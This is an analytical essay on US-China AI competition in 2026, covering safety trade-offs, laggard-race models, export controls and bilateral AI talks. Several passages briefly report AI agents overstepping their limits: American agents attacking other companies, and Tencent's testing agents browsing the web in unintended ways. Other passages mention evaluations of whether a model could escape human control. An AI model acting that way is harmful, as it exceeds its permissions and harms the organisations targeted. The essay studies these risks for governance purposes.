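Several Chinese companies became more careful in the second half of 2026, and Tencent has explained its changes in the most detail. When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said it had trained the model on defensive security data. The data included finding and fixing software flaws but not building hacking tools or breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also said its tests showed that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

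Two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited Hy4 and found no obvious risk from its offensive abilities, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. On 20 November Tencent published the weights with a system card, which describes how it tested the model, the results and the known risks (凤凰网科技, *腾讯混元开源Hy4*, 2026). Thorbecke writes that the card runs to 81 pages and includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent outsiders, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

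Tencent deliberately left out training that would have made Hy4 better at testing customers' defences by attacking them. Customers may want that ability, so leaving it out was a safety tax, though probably a small one. Tencent also sold access to Hy4 for 16 days before giving away the weights, which it cannot take back, though the delay may have had causes other than safety.

Z.ai dealt with the same danger differently. After training GLM-5.3 to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments, it limited access to selected security partners. According to Thorbecke, it also carried out security reviews before releasing the weights in stages. This resembles Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to a small group of defenders first, and it delays wider release instead of reducing the model's performance. But once Z.ai has published the weights, it can no longer choose who uses them.

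Thorbecke lists three other changes. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model, and DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. DeepSeek had first launched V4 Pro in April, so many people may have been using it before the assessment. Alibaba also kept a more powerful version of its model closed. Keeping a model closed makes misuse easier to control, but it may also be more profitable because competitors cannot copy the model. Thorbecke's column includes no test results for any of the three companies.

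These companies gave up some performance, openness or time while China was still behind, which counts against a simple version of the argument about laggards. But the changes mostly dealt with misuse, and none involved stopping training, which OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. Meanwhile, Tencent was using Hy4 to speed up its own AI research. Hy4 and a research agent called Hyra 2.0 improved the training system for a smaller model so that it processed 20.1 per cent more data in the same time.

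### Speed before caution in Washington

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Defense Department told its staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Alignment is part of what the safety tax pays for, so the world's strongest military has openly chosen not to pay all of it. If less capable states are less willing to pay the tax, we would expect this choice from a country that was behind.

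Other federal leaders have also put the race first. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but called losing the American edge a national security threat. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, repeats Johnson's remarks from Axios.

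Chen also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who thinks the United States is setting safety aside because it fears China will catch up. A state newspaper has a clear incentive to print that criticism, but Trump's and Johnson's statements support it. They also fit the argument that a leader is less willing to wait when a rival is close behind.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause training shows that a company can face the same pressure. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Yet Anthropic did pause some training that summer, so a company may be more careful than it is willing to promise.

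Not all American companies have become more cautious. In June 2026 OpenAI made its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The Chinese government has not called for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fear-mongering that would encourage confrontation. Chinese officials say that people must keep control of AI, but any government can say this without giving anything up. A statement is better evidence when it requires a sacrifice, as the Defense Department's does if its staff act on it.

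### Other explanations for the difference

Chinese developers may do less about loss of control because they think it is a distant problem. Chan argues that American companies expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, and perhaps soon. Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe this is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. From outside, a state that skips safety work because it thinks the risk is low looks the same as the laggard in the models, which skips it despite a high risk because it badly wants to win.

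Some evidence supports Chan. The state-linked think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near term. Chan's account also explains why Chinese companies changed course in the autumn. By then, American AI agents had attacked other companies and Chinese state media had covered the attacks widely, which made the danger easier to see even though China's position in the race had not obviously changed.

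Other evidence suggests that some people in China take the danger seriously. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of the risk of losing control of AI. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* infers from Chinese policy that officials think AI could plausibly cause a mass-casualty event soon. Tencent has described an early self-improvement loop in which a preview version of Hy4 proposed changes to its own training, ran experiments and learned from the results. Chan's explanation also does little to account for weak safeguards in biology, since a terrorist could misuse a model that can't improve itself.

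Being behind may itself cause the belief that Chan describes. If Chinese developers think the worst dangers are far away because they lack chips, then being behind makes them less careful because the dangers seem distant, not because they want to win at any cost. Better information about the risk could then change their behaviour even if the race continued.

A shortage of computing power can also affect safety directly. Safety tests need chips, and a filter that checks every conversation needs them all the time. In August, a senior Tencent executive, Tang Daosheng, admitted that a severe shortage across the company had slowed its model training and products, according to 爱范儿's *实测混元Hy4 Preview* (2026). A company in this position might not have enough chips to run strong filters. But publishing the results of tests it has already run takes no chips, so the shortage cannot explain why Chinese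 companies published so few results.

Open-weight business models explain part of the difference in safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot filter, monitor or shut down the copies other people run. Even if a Chinese and an American company trained their models equally carefully, the open Chinese model would be easier to misuse than the closed American one. A fairer comparison of effort would test Chinese and American open-weight models on the same servers.

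Companies may have chosen open weights partly because they were behind. A developer without the best model can still attract users by giving its model away. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies for turning such adoption into income, and adds that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial role. If being behind led companies to open their weights, and open weights weakened their safeguards, then being behind affected safety without anyone deciding to skip tests.

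State control may explain which safeguards are weak. The China Media Project asks why such a heavily regulated industry trails on a basic problem like jailbreaks. One answer is that companies work hardest on what regulators check, which in China is mainly political and social content. The same concern with control could make Beijing stricter about AI that acts by itself. Thorbecke argues that officials have little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if doing so threatens the Communist Party's power.

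Finally, China may do more safety work than it publishes, or have more accidents than it admits. Authoritarian governments often have reasons to hide failures, and a company might keep a bad test result secret to avoid trouble with regulators. Fewer tests would then be published than were run, and we wouldn't know how many companies had run them.

At least one Chinese company has disclosed an incident. In October 2026, Tencent said that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had looked for information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its own models were not responsible and that it had found no deliberate targeting, and it promised tighter controls. One admission does not show how many other incidents stay secret. The longer public list of American accidents could mean that American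 agents are more dangerous, or only that American companies admit more.

### Why two countries are too few

The table compares the main observations with what the argument about laggards predicts.

| Observation | Does it fit? | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers published few safety tests | Yes | No law required them, and companies may keep results secret |
| GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Yes | Its weights are open, and regulators focus on political content |
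| American companies paused some training | Yes, if their lead made a pause affordable | They had just had serious accidents |
| China tests models before public release | No | The tests protect political control |
| Chinese companies added safeguards while still behind | No | American accidents made the danger clearer |
| The American government puts speed first | Only as a reaction to a close rival | It believes that regulation harms the industry |

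Every observation has at least one plausible explanation besides China's position in the race. China and the United States also differ in their political systems, access to chips, business models and beliefs about risk. With only two countries, we cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of being behind. China has been behind throughout, so we also cannot compare its behavior when behind with its behavior when ahead.

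Stafford and colleagues' model is hard to test against China's conduct because it allows laggards to be either careful or careless, depending on their enmity, meaning how bad they think a rival's victory would be. Without separate evidence of how strong China's enmity toward the United States is, either kind of conduct would fit the model.

The two governments also react to each other. Some of Washington's haste is a response to China's progress, and some of the new caution in Chinese companies may be a response to American accidents. If China had been much further behind, the United States might have paid more of the safety tax, which would have changed how the two countries' records compare.

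## Ways to make safety cheaper or easier to accept for states that are behind

Other countries can influence how much safety work a lagging state does by sharing safety methods with it, offering it technology in return for restraint, changing how far behind it is, or giving it less to fear from losing. Most of these measures can backfire. Sharing safety methods, for example, can make a disaster more likely.

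### Sharing safety methods

A state avoids most of the cost of safety research if someone else has already done it. Sun and colleagues, for example, published a training method that makes models safer with little loss of reasoning ability, and a small national laboratory could use it without repeating their work.

Governments faced a similar question with nuclear weapons. In 1962 the American defence official John McNaughton gave a public speech about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear warheads. The United States hoped the Soviet Union would fit similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. The United States could share the idea without revealing how its own warheads worked.

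Pakistan was a harder case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, according to American press reports from 2007. It provided training, helicopters and detection equipment, but not the locks it used on its own weapons. American officials thought that sharing the locks might be illegal, and Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. Fitting a lock to a warhead would also have required close cooperation, which could have revealed secrets on both sides.

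With AI, too, safety work is easiest to share when it reveals little about a country's best systems. Rivals could exchange procedures for containing agents and handling accidents, or work together to stop criminals from misusing older models. They could also build tools together to check whether each side is keeping an agreement.

Other methods are riskier to share. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon. Even a safety test can reveal dangerous information, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to include what the builder would need to know.

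Sharing safety methods helps states that are unable to do safety work more than states that are unwilling to accept the delay. Chinese companies already have skilled engineers, so new methods alone may not lead them to test more or publish more of their results.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer to use. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the added safety. Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the consequences.

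Stafford and colleagues show that risk compensation can more than cancel out an improvement in safety. In one example, the leader is at level 2 of three levels of knowledge, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is low, at 0.3. Each attempt with a version one level below the best a state can build has a 5 per cent risk of disaster. They then vary the full risk, which is the risk of disaster in each attempt with the most powerful version a state can build.

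- If the full risk is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker, safer version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but the leader uses the safer version. If the laggard catches up, both switch to the most powerful version.
- Below about 17 per cent, both states always use the most powerful version they have.

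Suppose the full risk starts at 25 per cent and researchers reduce it to 18 per cent. If the laggard catches up, both states will now use a version they would previously have avoided. The leader expects this, so it stops waiting and tries to win before that happens. If the risk falls further, to 15 per cent, the laggard gambles as well.

The table shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, calculated by applying the model to the values behind two of the paper's charts.

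| Full risk of each attempt | Chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.3 | Chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Research that reduces the full risk from 25 to 15 per cent therefore quadruples the chance of disaster when enmity is low, but cuts it by about two-fifths when enmity is high. The more hostile states were already using their most powerful versions, so they could not take on any more risk.

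Safety gains always lower the chance of disaster once both states use their most powerful versions at every stage. In these examples, they do so when the full risk is below about 17 per cent at an enmity of 0.3, or about 30 per cent at 0.6. But even if the full risk fell almost to 5 per cent, the less hostile states would face about a 5 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 4 per cent at the start. To avoid this, researchers would have to make the weaker version much safer too.

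Major militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons because they fear killing civilians or starting a war by accident. Stafford and colleagues think a modest safety improvement might persuade them that the weapons are ready even though large risks remain. Nuclear locks could have a similar effect. If Pakistan trusted its locks completely, it might see less need to keep its warheads apart from its missiles.

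The paper suggests researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it greatly reduces the risk. They might also work on a less powerful version of the AI, to give states a safer alternative to the most dangerous one. That could also backfire if a state that would otherwise have deployed nothing decides to deploy the safer version.

These results come from a model in which states know the risks exactly. A real government may not notice that a system has become slightly safer, or may already be using it because it underestimates the danger. In either case, sharing safety methods is more likely to help. The worry that sharing will encourage deployment also matters much less for AI that companies have already released to millions of people than for a weapon that no army has yet used.

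### Technology in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly a trade in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares technical knowledge with these states and helps them run their nuclear programmes more safely. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons but only nine have, though the protection of nuclear-armed allies also helps explain why so few have done so.

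They propose a similar bargain for AI, in which the leader regularly shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race for the most dangerous technology. The leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or share particular discoveries on a schedule. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again.

Both sides can gain from this. The laggard doesn't have to pay to rediscover what the leader already knows, and it gets technology the leader has already tested, so it can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader no longer has to hurry to stay ahead of a competitor.

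The laggard's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep its side of a deal. Suppose the laggard would have a 20 per cent chance of winning if it raced now, and the leader offered it an annual payment to stay out. After five years out of the race, its chance might be only 1 per cent. The leader would then have little reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would reject the offer. If the leader made a single large payment instead, the laggard could take the money and carry on racing.

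Sharing discoveries keeps the trailing state from falling too far behind, so it can still credibly threaten to rejoin the race. But the leader then has to accept a permanent potential competitor, and a government that wants a lead no one can challenge will not agree to that.

Whether a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race also depends on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the laggard just has to be far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and the prize for finishing first is also high, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind poses no threat, so the leader has no reason to share anything with it, while one that is too close may prefer its good chance of winning outright to anything the leader would offer.

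China is only about half a year behind the United States on some measures, which may be too close for a bargain. Most other countries are so far behind that they have little to threaten with. The model does not specify how many months apart two states should be for a bargain, so it cannot be used to tell whether any real pair is in the suitable range.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even when neither side can fully observe what the other is doing. A leader can hide a discovery, for example, but it usually has to reveal something to earn money from a product based on that discovery.

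A harder problem is deciding which technology is safe to share. Some critics argue that even civilian nuclear help has spread knowledge useful for weapons, and civilian and military uses are probably harder to separate in AI. A discovery that makes a model better at planning a company's deliveries could also make it better at planning an invasion. Such a trade also has little political support. Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

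### Export controls or help with catching up

The United States has instead tried to keep China behind by limiting its access to chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced American AI chip China could buy, and only under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments of those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the company is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

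Controls like these can make a race safer if they push the laggard so far behind that it gives up. If they don't, they may leave it frustrated but still able to gamble, which is the most dangerous position in Stafford and colleagues' model when enmity is high.

The simple rule for a single choice shows how narrow the difference between hurrying and waiting can be. A state that is behind and certain to lose if it waits will hurry when enmity × (risk of disaster + chance of winning) is greater than the risk of disaster. If its enmity is 0.6 and hurrying brings a 10 per cent risk of disaster, it will hurry when its chance of winning is above about 6.7 per cent.

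| Situation | Chance of winning by hurrying | Enmity × (risk + chance) | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20% | 0.18 | Hurries |
| Weak controls | 10% | 0.12 | Hurries |
| Strong controls | 5% | 0.09 | Waits |
| Strong controls that raise enmity to 0.7 | 5% | 0.105 | Hurries |

Under the weak controls, the world faces the same risk of disaster as before. The strong controls work only if they don't make the laggard much more hostile. Two policies that each seem helpful can also interfere with each other. If the leader then shared safety research that halved the risk of disaster to 5 per cent, a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would start to gamble again, because 0.06 is greater than 0.05.

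China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that a suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. This suggests that the controls add to the conflict between the two countries, but a trade dispute is weak evidence that China now sees an American victory in AI as much worse than it did before.

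US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may keep working for years, though they also give China a reason to invest in replacements. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China behind without forcing it out of the race, so the danger would depend largely on how much China feared losing.

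Safety tests and filters also need chips, so chip controls could weaken safety even at a Chinese company that doesn't want to take risks. A government could reduce this problem by allowing access to computing power only for safety work, but it would have to make sure that nobody used that access to train stronger models.

Helping a hostile laggard catch up could make it more careful, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, but the same help could bring a patient laggard into the race. More capable systems could also make any later war more destructive. A leader would take these risks only if it were very sure of its rival's intentions, and in that case enmity would probably be low already.

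Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity between rivals may work better than changing the capability gap between them. But lower enmity also makes small safety improvements more likely to backfire, so friendlier rivals should be more careful about when they share these improvements.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments took small steps towards cooperation when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks were due by November.

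The United States and China did not fully agree even on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it to. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst interviewed by VOA, said that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

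In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This could make safety cheaper for Chinese companies, but exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to use them. The governments scheduled another round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

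Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This seems broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

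The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

| Subject | What the governments announced or described | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A channel for serious incidents | Which incidents it covers and what each side must disclose |
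| Testing | An American expectation that they will exchange practices | Any duty to test models or share the results |
| Military use | Human involvement in major decisions, according to Bessent | A written text, a definition of involvement and a way to check it |
| Chips | No settlement | American controls and possible Chinese retaliation |
| Speed of development | No limit | Whether either side would accept one |

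None of these steps makes winning the race less attractive, so they probably have little effect on how much of the safety tax either country will accept. Bessent himself said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump also opposes global rules on AI, while China wants the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

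The talks may still reduce enmity over time. Officials who regularly discuss accidents may become better at judging whether the other side's fears are genuine. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He also thought talking could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

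### Verifying restraint

A promise to slow down is worth more if each side can check that the other is keeping it. The state in the earlier example values racing alone at 0.9, joint restraint at 0.8, a race between both sides at 0.4 and holding back alone at 0.2, so it races even if it is certain that its rival will not.

If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability p, and both sides then go back to racing, cheating on an honest rival is worth 0.9 − 0.5p on average. Keeping the agreement is better if p is above 0.2, so inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

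Checks also protect a state whose rival cheats. If inspectors catch the rival in time, the honest state can start racing again and get 0.4 instead of 0.2. Verification can therefore make holding back worthwhile even for a state that strongly distrusts its rival. In this example, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to hold back too. With an 80 per cent chance, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent.

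The calculation depends on catching the cheat early enough. If a state could win the race within a week of breaking the agreement, an inspector's report a month later would be useless. False alarms also give states less reason to sign. If inspectors wrongly ended one honest agreement in ten, the average value of mutual restraint would fall from 0.8 to 0.76.

It is much easier to check a promise about how many chips a state has than one about how they are used. Large data centres need a lot of power and thousands of chips, so inspectors can look for the buildings and count the equipment. To tell what the chips are doing, inspectors might need access to records of training runs, which could also reveal a company's most valuable secrets.

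The promise Bessent described, to keep people involved in military decisions, would be especially hard to verify. An army could put an officer at every screen but allow only a few seconds to approve the machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such advice unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Even with such definitions, inspectors would struggle to observe how officers behaved in a secret command centre.

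Countries could begin with promises that reveal less, such as reporting accidents or letting outsiders test a released model. These would give both governments some experience of checking each other before they had to rely on it for something more important, though they would not prove that either side was holding back its most advanced work.

### Security guarantees for threatened states

A state that does less safety work because it fears invasion may need protection more than safety research. An ally can promise to defend it, which makes defeat less likely if the state waits for a safer system.

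Suppose a threatened state has an enmity of 0.9 and will certainly lose if it waits without help. An untested system would give it a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk of causing a shared disaster, so it hurries under the simple rule. How good the ally's promise has to be depends on what the ally would do if the state used the system anyway.

If the ally would then withdraw its protection, the state waits only if that protection is at least about 19 per cent likely to save it. If the ally would help regardless, the state waits only if the chance is at least about 63 per cent, because it can gamble first and still hope for rescue, which is a form of moral hazard. A guarantee with safety conditions can therefore do more for safety than an unconditional one, but the threatened state may not believe that its ally would abandon it over an untested drone.

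Protection by nuclear-armed allies helps explain why so few countries have built nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that security guarantees can make restraint easier for states to accept. American protection may also have made it easier for European governments to be cautious about military AI.

Ukraine shows the danger of relying on a weak promise. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom gave it security assurances. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Another threatened state might reasonably conclude that it should keep even an unreliable weapon if that weapon could help it survive.

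An ally can make its promise more believable by sending tested weapons, so the state would have less need for unreliable ones. The ally could also supply engineers to test the drones the state builds itself, which would help if the state lacked both time and experts.

Security guarantees are much less useful for great powers. No ally could promise to protect China from the United States, and Russia fears that its nuclear forces are threatened by the same countries that would have to reassure it. Those countries could instead limit the weapons that threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but Russia would have to be able to verify those limits.
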